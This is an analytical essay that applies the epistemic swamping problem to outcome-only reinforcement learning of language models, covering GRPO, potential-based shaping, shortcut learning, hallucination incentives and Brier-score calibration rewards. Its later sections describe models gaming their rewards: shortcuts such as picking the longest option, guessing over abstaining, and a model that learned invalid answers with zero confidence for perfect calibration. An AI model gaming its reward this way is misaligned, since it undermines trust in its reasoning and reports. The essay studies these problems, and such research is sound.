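Plato's dialogue gives him some support, since asking which of two guides is more useful sounds like asking which position is better to be in. But Socrates assumes that the man with only a right opinion is right. If we also imagine that he'll be right at every junction, he is as good a guide as the man who knows the way.

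Like Zagzebski's account, Olsson's reply also faces the difficulty that including the source can raise the total value without improving the belief itself. Reliabilists count reliability as part of knowledge, so they can say that the map-reader is in a better position than the guesser. This doesn't show that her belief is better, and Olsson doesn't claim that it does. Someone who thought the swamping problem was about beliefs will think he has left it unsolved.

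### Beliefs that last

Olsson's second proposal, which is more directly about the belief itself, is that reliably formed true beliefs last longer. Suppose an unreliable navigation system correctly tells you at the first junction that Larissa is to the right, but at a later junction sends you down a road that ends in the middle of nowhere. You decide the system can't be trusted and start to doubt what it told you earlier, so you may give up a true belief.

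A later false belief can make you abandon a true one, but when an unreliable machine makes a good espresso and then a terrible one, the second cup doesn't make the first disappear. Olsson therefore thinks the analogy between beliefs and espresso fails even when we look only at the product.

He supports the proposal with two inequalities:

- P(the belief lasts | it is true and reliably formed) > P(the belief lasts | it is true and unreliably formed)
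- P(you reach Larissa | your true belief lasts) > P(you reach Larissa | you lose your true belief)

Olsson wants to conclude that you are more likely to reach Larissa if your true belief is reliably formed. As he points out, probabilities can't always be chained in this way. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that academic philosophers are well paid. The inference works if reliability makes no further difference to your chances once we know whether your belief has lasted, which Olsson thinks is plausible here. This condition probably isn't quite met, because a reliable system will also help you at later junctions, but that only makes the conclusion more likely.

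Dogmatists are less of a problem for this view than they were for Plato's, because Olsson claims only that a larger proportion of true beliefs last when they are reliably formed than when they are not. This can be so even if some dogmatists hold on to true beliefs that they didn't form reliably.

The proposal needs three conditions beyond the original four. Most of your other methods must be reliable, so that you notice when something has gone wrong. You must be willing to give up beliefs, and you must keep track of where they came from, since otherwise you won't know which ones to doubt. This last condition is the most doubtful. Olsson cites psychological experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs, and often kept a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Gilbert Harman took such experiments to show that people don't generally keep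 track of their reasons. Olsson replies that the participants had no stake in the beliefs being tested. He expects scientists and politicians to do better, because they may have to defend what they say. If he's right, reliability makes true beliefs last longer mainly in settings where people expect to have to defend them.

Olsson regards this as a complement to the conditional probability solution. The two are compatible, but the conditions that strengthen one weaken the other. If you quickly find out that your navigation system is bad, you'll lose some true beliefs that you got from it, so reliability makes a big difference to how long your beliefs last. But you'll also replace the system sooner, so your prospects at later junctions won't be much worse than those of someone who had a good system from the start. If you never find out, you'll keep those true beliefs, but your prospects at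 later junctions will be much worse.

The extra value is also mainly practical. A true belief that lasts is more likely to get you to Larissa, and Pritchard can accept that knowledge has practical advantages. Olsson thinks a veritist might also count a lasting true belief as epistemically better, which seems reasonable because the believer has the truth for longer. But this again depends on the future, since how long the traveller's belief would have lasted makes no difference if he dies tonight.

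### What might have happened instead

A reliabilist could avoid relying on the future by appealing to what would or could have happened, as Sanford Goldberg does in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*. Goldman and Olsson mention two such properties, sensitivity and safety, in another context, as ways for reliabilists to rule out luck. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false, and safe if it couldn't easily have been false. A traveller who dies tonight, before reaching another junction, can still have a safe belief about the road.

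But being reliably formed doesn't guarantee either property. The driver who looks at the one real barn among the façades is using generally reliable eyesight, but he could easily have been looking at a façade. A reliabilist might therefore say that reliably formed beliefs are usually safe in normal surroundings, but then their advantage would again depend on circumstances, much as it did with the four conditions.

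Safety faces the same difficulty as the coffee machine that could have coped with different beans. Someone who crosses a gorge on a rotten bridge that happens to hold is just as much on the other side as someone who crossed on a sound one. We prefer the sound bridge because people will want to cross it tomorrow. Goldman and Olsson similarly give us a good reason to prefer reliable sources, and to prefer the position of someone who has one and will need it again, but no reason to think that that person's present belief, considered on its own, is epistemically better than a lucky guess.

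## Does an outcome-only signal reward luck as much as skill?

On a single answer, an outcome-only signal rewards luck as much as skill. The flawed pencil solution, whose two errors cancelled, earns the same reward of 1 as the sound one. But training scores many answers and uses the scores to change the policy, the rule that produces answers. A method that succeeds more often will therefore earn more total reward, even though each success earns the same amount. Goldman and Olsson defended reliable methods because they are likely to produce further true beliefs, and outcome-only training favours reliable methods for a related reason, though both depend on conditions that can fail.

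### How the reward changes the policy

Let q be a problem and y a complete solution, including both the working and the final answer. The outcome reward is:

R(y) = 1 if the final answer in y is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The policy π(y | q) is the probability that the model writes y when given q. It depends on the model's parameters, which we can call θ. Training tries to raise the average reward:

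J(θ) = Σ π(y | q) × R(y)

The sum runs over all possible solutions, so J is the model's chance of getting q right.

To raise J, the program has to work out how J would respond to a small change in each parameter. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, written ∇. Changing the parameters changes how likely a solution is but not whether its answer is right, so only π varies. Since ∇π = π × ∇log π, we get the policy gradient:

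∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | q) × R(y) × ∇log π(y | q)

This is an average over the model's own solutions, so the program can estimate it from a sample of them. For each sampled solution, training adds a push to make that solution more likely, in proportion to its reward. When the reward is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, only the right ones get a push, so the model is in effect trained to imitate its own right solutions.

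Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average push, because the probabilities of all the solutions must add up to 1 and so can't all rise at once. If we subtract the average reward, the update pushes right solutions up and wrong ones down, and our estimate of the average push usually becomes less noisy.

The same idea works for individual steps. The advantage of a step is how much better the expected reward is after that step than the policy's average from the same point:

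A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem together with the working so far, and a is a possible next step. V(s) is the expected reward from s if the model carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it takes step a first and then carries on as usual. If a model has a 60% chance of solving the pencil problem, and writing "6 × 14 = 84" raises this to 90%, the advantage of that step is 0.3.

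Estimating V often requires a second large network, called a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by comparing several solutions to the same problem, as Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, explain. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give its advantage for the i-th solution in a group as:

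Â(yᵢ) = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If six out of eight solutions are right, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the group has no effect on the policy.

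An outcome-only reward gives every part of a solution the whole solution's score. The false line "6 × 14 = 86" in the lucky pencil solution therefore gets the same score as the true line "6 × 14 = 84" in the sound one.

### Half sound method, half guesswork

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. Half the time it uses a sound method, which is right 90% of the time, and half the time it guesses, which is right 25% of the time. Out of every 1,000 answers, the sound method produces 450 right answers and guessing produces 125. So about 22% of the right answers are lucky guesses, and they earn the same reward as the others.

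Now discard the wrong answers and retrain the model on the right ones. Assume that the retrained model uses each method as often as it appears in this set, and that neither method gets more or less accurate. The sound method's share rises to 450/575, or 78%. If we repeat the process, the shares change like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Sound method's share | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
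| 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 93% | 85% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% |

In the table, a method's new share equals its old share times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. The ratio of sound answers to guesses therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, each round.

GRPO gives a similar result without discarding anything. In a large group, μ is 0.575 and σ is about 0.49. A right answer scores +0.86 whichever method produced it, and a wrong answer scores −1.16. The sound method is usually right, so it averages +0.66, while guessing averages −0.66.

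These scores fit both principles that Carter and Jarvis thought led to absurdity. If an answer is right, the method behind it makes no difference to its score, as expected from the Swamping Thesis. The same is true if the answer is wrong, which matches the Swamping Thesis Complement. A sound method that goes wrong once gets the same penalty as a bad guess, as with the careful doctor and the quack who made the same wrong diagnosis. A good method never improves the score of any particular answer, yet the policy comes to use it almost all the time. This illustrates how someone could accept both principles and still strongly prefer good methods, though it doesn't settle whether the doctor's belief is better than the quack's.

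### When does sound reasoning earn more credit?

Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let α be the chance that a solution has the right answer if its reasoning is correct, and β the chance if its reasoning is incorrect. By "correct" they mean both logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of solutions whose reasoning is correct. The average reward is then:

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

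Solutions with correct reasoning earn α on average. Subtracting μ from α, and then from β, gives the average advantage for each kind of reasoning:

- Correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- Incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. In the multiple-choice example, α is 0.9, β is 0.25 and p is 0.5, which gives average advantages of +0.66 and −0.66.

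The proof assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence and attribute to what models learn before reinforcement learning begins. It also assumes that the group is large enough to give stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers. From these assumptions, they conclude that correct reasoning becomes steadily more common as training goes on.

The algebra is correct, but it does not fully support this conclusion. The proof concerns averages over solutions to a single problem, while a real update changes parameters that affect every problem. A change that helps with one problem could encourage bad reasoning on another. The proof therefore establishes only the average direction of the training signal, and experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model follows it.

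The algebra isn't specific to correct reasoning, either. If we divide solutions into any two groups, the group that is right more often gets the positive average. Wen and colleagues do this with long and short solutions. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training because longer reasoning was more often right, and that the same tendency might explain why models overthink easy problems.

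In Olsson's terms, outcome-only training responds to indicator value, since it reinforces whatever tends to accompany right answers. That includes correct reasoning, but it would also include neat layout if the model happened to write more neatly when its reasoning was sound.

### A shortcut that works just as well

Now suppose the model uses a shortcut instead of guessing. In the training questions, the correct option tends to be the longest, so choosing the longest option is right 90% of the time. The model uses this shortcut for half of its answers and the sound method for the other half.

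Discarding the wrong answers now leaves equal numbers from each method, so their shares stay at 50% however many times we retrain. Under GRPO, right answers score +0.33 and wrong ones −3, and both methods average zero, so the signal no longer distinguishes them. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples, so chance could push the model towards either method.

If the shortcut works slightly better than the sound method, the signal favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always be greater than β, in which case training could reinforce incorrect reasoning. They also expect β to fall as training weeds out spurious methods. That may happen in some models, but weeding out can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model starts with the sound method half the time, a plain guess 40% of the time, and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time for the remaining 10%:

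| Rounds of retraining | Sound (90% right) | Guess (25% right) | Shortcut (95% right) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 39% |
| 1 | 69.8% | 15.5% | 14.7% | 59% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.3% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 1.4% | 18.8% | 90.2% |
| 30 | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 95% |

At first α is far greater than β, and use of the sound method rises sharply. But training removes the guesses much faster than anything else, so nearly all the unsound answers soon come from the shortcut. By the third round, β is higher than α. Use of the sound method then starts to fall, and after 30 rounds the shortcut is more common. An early rise in sound reasoning therefore may not last.

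Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more abstract account of the same problem in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They assume that once we know a training problem's shortcut feature (such as which option is longest), also knowing its logical structure doesn't help us predict the reward. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn, and conclude that training will be biased towards it. The proof is informal and depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption is plausible for the longest-option shortcut, since comparing lengths is easier than solving the problem, but it need not be true of every shortcut.

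Their argument about data is still useful. If a model relies on a shortcut, more problems of the same kind won't correct it, because the shortcut works on those too. Suppose the longest option is correct for only 60% of the questions the model will face after training. A model that always chooses the longest option will get the other 40% wrong, whether it trained on a thousand questions or a million. The training set needs questions on which the shortcut fails in order to expose it.

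Sang and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI agents that research questions on the open web. They warn that outcome-driven training may make these agents invent more false claims, because it can reward chance associations as well as answers based on facts.

A simple reliabilist would have trouble calling a right answer from the shortcut lucky. On the training questions, choosing the longest option is as reliable as the sound method, so if one produces knowledge, the other does too. Someone who thinks the sound answer is better needs more than a success rate to explain why, as Sylvan did when comparing the child who sees an apple with the equally reliable clairvoyant. An outcome-only signal reflects only success rates. It favours reliability over luck, but only reliability on the training problems.

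### Goldman and Olsson's conditions, applied to training

Goldman and Olsson weren't writing about machine learning, and Wen and colleagues don't discuss epistemology, so the comparison between them has to be judged on its own merits.

Outcome-only training needs something close to each of the four conditions under which Goldman and Olsson thought a reliable method makes further truths likely. First, problems or attempts have to recur, because with only one problem and one solution, a lucky answer would be reinforced exactly as much as a sound one. Second, the model must be able to use the method again. Third, it must tend to reuse methods that succeeded. People may or may not do this, but the policy gradient makes the model more likely to. The fourth condition, that the method stays reliable in similar situations, is the hardest to meet, because a shortcut can work on every training question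 and fail on later ones.

Goldman and Olsson's traveller is better off with a reliable guide even before either guide has made a mistake, but training can't credit a method for later answers until the model has produced them. If every guess in a sample happens to be right, the guesses get as much credit as the sound solutions. The signal therefore favours the reliable method only because the unreliable one sometimes fails.

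Goldman and Olsson start with a reliable method and predict further truths. Training works in the opposite direction, starting with right answers and shifting towards the methods that probably produced them. The first round of retraining raised the sound method's share to 78%, which is also the probability that a right answer came from that method.

This gives training a good reason to favour reliable methods, but it doesn't make any single right answer better. The method earns the extra credit because it gets other answers right. Pritchard would object, as he did to Goldman and Olsson, that this shows the value of a reliable coffee machine without showing that any one cup it makes is better.

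### Step rewards that cancel out

Potential-based reward shaping, a well-known way to reward steps as well as answers, can't penalise the lucky pencil solution. The reason is the closest formal counterpart in reinforcement learning to the Swamping Thesis. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the method in 1999, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites it as a way to give a model more frequent feedback while keeping the best policy the same.

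Suppose a solution goes through the stages s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, where s₀ is the bare problem and s_T is the finished solution. We give each stage a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising it looks. Every finished solution has a potential of 0. We then reward each step by the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up these rewards over a whole solution gives:

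[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Adding the outcome reward gives a total of R(y) − Φ(s₀) for a solution y. Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem, so the step rewards lower every solution's total, and therefore every policy's average, by the same amount, and whichever policy was best without them is still best.

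(Some training programs count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The step reward is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the same cancellation leaves −Φ(s₀).)

We can try this on the pencil problem by letting the potential be the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Say it is 0.6 at the start, 0.9 after the correct multiplication and 0.1 after the incorrect one:

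| | First step | Second step | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1 | 0.4 |
| Flawed solution | −0.5 | −0.1 | +1 | 0.4 |

The flawed solution loses half a point for its multiplication error, but the sound solution loses more potential at the end, so their totals are equal once both have reached 75.

The step rewards can still affect how quickly the model learns. A program that credits each step separately can discourage "6 × 14 = 86" before enough wrong final answers have accumulated to identify it as a bad step. A misleading potential can slow learning in the same way. If the program uses only the totals, as in the simple version of GRPO above, the step rewards make no difference, because subtracting the group's average removes Φ(s₀).

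The potential measures only how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, and it cancels out of the total reward once the answer is known, which parallels the swamping problem. This cancellation follows from how we chose the step rewards, so it doesn't show that good reasoning matters only as a means to right answers, just as Pritchard's argument doesn't show that veritism is true.

Other step rewards don't cancel. When the process reward was the share of correct steps, the sound pencil solution scored 1 and the flawed one scored 0. Adding a tenth of this to the outcome reward makes the totals 1.1 and 1. The added reward can also change which policy is best. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time but has no correct steps would average 0.95, while a sound method that is right 90% of the time and always has correct steps would average 1. An engineer who uses such a reward gives up some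 right answers on the training problems for better reasoning. She may value good reasoning for its own sake or expect it to produce more right answers on other problems.

### Paying twice for the same prospect

Engineers often create step rewards from outcomes by having a model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that how engineers use this count matters.

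Rewarding each step by its advantage doesn't change which policy is best. The advantage is the expected change in the chance of success, so it works like a change in potential. A policy's total reward therefore differs from its true average reward only by a constant. This holds whichever policy finishes the partial solutions, even a bad one.

If they instead reward each step by Q, the chance of success after that step, the rewards don't cancel. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that scores highest under these rewards falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

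A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can begin a problem with a familiar method or a new one, and each takes two steps. The familiar method leads to the right answer 90% of the time. The new method would always work if the model finished it properly, but at present the model would finish it correctly only 20% of the time. The model chooses each method half the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.55:

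| | Total if the reward is Q | Total if the reward is the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.35 + 0 = 0.35 |
| New method, finished properly | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | −0.35 + 0.8 = 0.45 |

The new method is better, and the advantages rank it higher. Rewarding Q favours the familiar method because it counts the same good prospect twice, once after the first step and again after the second. This is like adding the value of Dutant's winning ticket to the value of the boat, and here it leads to the wrong policy.

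### Is it harder to learn from outcomes alone?

Even if rewarding outcomes favours sound methods in the long run, it might take too much data to get there. Jia and colleagues conclude that a program needs surprisingly little extra data when it has no scores for individual steps.

They consider offline learning, where the program has a fixed collection of past solutions and can't try new ones. It sees only the total reward for each solution, and it looks for a set of step rewards that add up to approximately the right totals. It can then use these estimates as if someone had scored every step. For a given policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about:

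H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the collection, K is the number of candidate reward rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the collection covers the steps that the new policy would take. If the new policy takes some step ten times as often as the old solutions did, C is at least 10.

This is surprising because errors in the estimates could cancel, as they did in the lucky pencil solution. The program might rate one step too high and another too low by the same amount, and still get the total right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors soon become detectable if different solutions pass through the same stages, because some solutions will include the overrated step without the underrated one, and their totals will be wrong.

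The result rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward rule is among those the program considers.
- The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the steps.
- The collection has good coverage of individual steps, though it needn't cover whole solutions.

The last two are doubtful for language models. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and the old solutions chose at random. A policy that always makes the first choice takes each of its steps twice as often as the old solutions did, so C is 2, but it produces its complete solution about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues' result is impressive because it depends on the 2 rather than the million. However, they point out that when a model writes text fragment by fragment, each stage usually includes everything written so far. Two solutions that differ at the start can then never pass through the same stage later.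 Covering the steps therefore requires covering whole solutions, which makes the guarantee weakest for language models, the case that matters most here.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome rewards require. When the total is a sum, the number of solutions needed grows with H⁴ for outcome rewards, where H is the number of steps, while the known minimum for process rewards grows with H³. For a 20-step task, outcome rewards therefore need about 20 times as many solutions, ignoring constants. Ren and Xie also prove that no method of learning from outcomes can avoid this growth in general.

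They then drop the assumption about sums and suppose that a solution succeeds only if every step does. Learning can then become impractical. For a 20-step task, their bound implies that a program might need over 260,000 solutions to get within an eighth of the best possible success rate, and each extra step doubles that number. A solution can't succeed by luck in this kind of task, because one wrong step makes it fail. But successes are so rare in the data that the program has almost nothing to learn from.

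Reasoning models usually learn online, producing new solutions during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that outcome rewards are again almost as good as process rewards when coverage is good, requiring roughly H times as many attempts. But they also construct two-step problems that are easy to learn from process rewards and much harder to learn from outcome rewards. With outcome rewards, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a smaller gap for a different task, training a program to check reasoning. By its formula, process labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 7 for 20-step reasoning and about 22 for 100-step reasoning.

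These results are about how quickly a program can find a policy that earns a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that is right as often as the sound method earns the same reward. A proof that outcome rewards are nearly as efficient as process rewards is therefore no evidence that outcome rewards lead to sound reasoning.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts before giving a verdict and is rewarded only for the verdict. The paper argues that the thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct if three conditions hold: the model can't already tell the answer before it starts to think, its verdicts are nearly always right, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The argument doesn't apply when the third condition fails, as it does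 for multiple-choice questions whose longest option is usually correct, because a model can get most of them right without taking any correct steps.

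## Can outcome scoring tell a guess from a well-founded answer?

A scorer can treat a guess differently from a well-founded answer without reading the reasoning. The simplest rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but a scorer can also let the model decline to answer, or have it state its confidence and compare that with whether the answer was right. If we count the stated confidence as part of the final result, the signal is still outcome-only, but it rewards different behaviour from the simplest rule.

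### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues think plausible falsehoods like these, which researchers call hallucinations, persist partly for the same reason that students bluff in exams.

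If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, then under right-or-wrong scoring that answer scores p on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model that guessed among four options had a p of 0.25, so its guesses averaged a quarter of a point each. Even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Suppose there are finitely many possible answers and the test-taker is sure that at least one of them would score 1. Then at least one answer must have some chance of scoring 1, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever else the test-taker believes about the question.

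Now compare a model that always admits when it is unsure with one that is otherwise the same but guesses. The guesser gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false claims. (The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).)

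This argument is about which behaviour scores best, and a model in training might not learn it. *KARL* (2026) provides some evidence that models do. In its experiments, training with a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but stopped the model from abstaining at all.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and setting the scores to match. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then:

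p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A sound method that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while a guess among four options averages 0.25 − 2.25 = −2. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

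Some national exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold t in each question, because it determines whether a model should answer. A model that is 60% sure should answer if t is 0.5 but not if t is 0.9.

The penalty makes guessing a bad policy, but a guess that comes off still earns 1, exactly as much as a well-founded answer.

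Engineers have tried similar rewards in training. A common choice gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, however hard the questions are. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a different reward that also favours admitting uncertainty over making a mistake. After training, a model that had rarely abstained did so on 55.2% of the questions in a factual test and 27.5% in a graduate-level science test. It abstained mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models.

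But a model can also learn to abstain too soon. Suppose that early in training it attempts a hard question eight times, and gives six wrong answers and two abstentions. With the common reward, the group's average is −0.75, so GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards abstaining, even though it might have learned to solve the problem. Once it abstains every time, every attempt gets the same reward and learning stops. *KARL* reports this kind of collapse, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its own analysis of the problem a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The penalty may therefore be a poor way to train a model that is still learning, even though it gives the right rule for when a finished model should answer.

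### Scoring a stated confidence

A threshold also reveals very little about how sure the model is. We learn more if the model has to attach a number to each answer, such as 0.9 for "90% sure", but it is hard to get the model to report that number honestly.

Weather forecasters faced this problem long ago. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the ordinary reward for a right answer:

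R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the term (q − p)² is never negative and is 0 only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both points.

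(Like the reliability of a clock-reading, an answer's "true chance" is a fact about a type. It is roughly how often answers of that sort turn out right, given what the model can work out.)

Here are the rewards for the sound method and for a guess among four options:

| | If right | If wrong | Average for the sound method | Average for a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | −0.36 |
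| States 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.3875 | 0.0625 |

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99, more than twice as much as an equally right answer given with 0.25 confidence. The score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, not on the reasoning behind it. A guesser who claims to be 90% sure and happens to be right therefore also scores 0.99. Overstating confidence lowers a guesser's score only on average, because most of the guesses are wrong.

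The order reverses when the answers are wrong. If the careful doctor and the quack make the same wrong diagnosis, and she says she is 90% sure while he says 25%, she loses 0.81 and he loses about 0.06. The rule is good at getting people to report their confidence honestly, but it would be a strange measure of how good each diagnosis was.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, connect this reward to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Imagine setting the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and treat a stated confidence of q as a decision to answer at thresholds below q and abstain at the rest. If we give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), the weighted average scores are:

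- Right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
- Wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These rewards are exactly those in Damani and colleagues' formula, and they explain the figure of 0.4375. A model that states 0.25 answers at thresholds carrying 43.75% of the total weight, and its lucky guess scores 1 at each of them. The guess isn't penalized for being a guess, but it earns nothing at the higher thresholds because the model does not answer there.

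### When it pays to be wrong

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because the credit for a correct answer is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If we double the penalty, a model that states its true chance p of being right averages p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 25% chance of being right would then score −0.125 on average with its best answer, but could score 0 by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

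Tan and colleagues trained a small model with 3 billion parameters and found that doubling the Brier penalty can sharply reduce accuracy. On the hardest questions in one reading task, the model scored 21.0% when rewarded only for correctness, 20.3% with the ordinary Brier penalty and 9.6% with the doubled one. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On another set, it made hardly any difference.

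The logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honest probabilities, has the same weakness. Damani and colleagues tested it on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. This problem did not appear when they used the logarithmic score on ordinary factual questions, so a bad incentive doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

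### What happened when models trained on it

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering these questions requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that low confidence would often be justified. One version was rewarded for correctness alone, and the other received the reward with the Brier penalty.

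They then tested both versions on HotpotQA questions with all the needed paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured after sorting the answers into groups by confidence. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than chance:

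| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar data, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar data, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar data, with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

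Adding the penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar data, the error was less than half that of the correctness reward alone, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues say there is still much to improve and that the model may be highly confident in several answers that contradict each other.

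The last column matters most for telling guesses from well-founded answers. The model that used the sound method for half its answers and guessed the rest was right 57.5% of the time. It could therefore have no calibration error by stating a confidence of 0.575 every time, without distinguishing its guesses from its sound answers. The Brier reward favours making the distinction. Always stating 0.575 would give an average reward of about 0.33, while stating 0.9 for the sound answers and 0.25 for the guesses would give about 0.44. In the experiment, the trained model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 69% of the time, which is a real improvement on chance but much less impressive than a calibration error of 0.03.

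Most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from the reward itself. Asking the correctness-trained model to reflect on its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with half a point for abstaining, which sets a single threshold at 0.5, left the error at 0.31.

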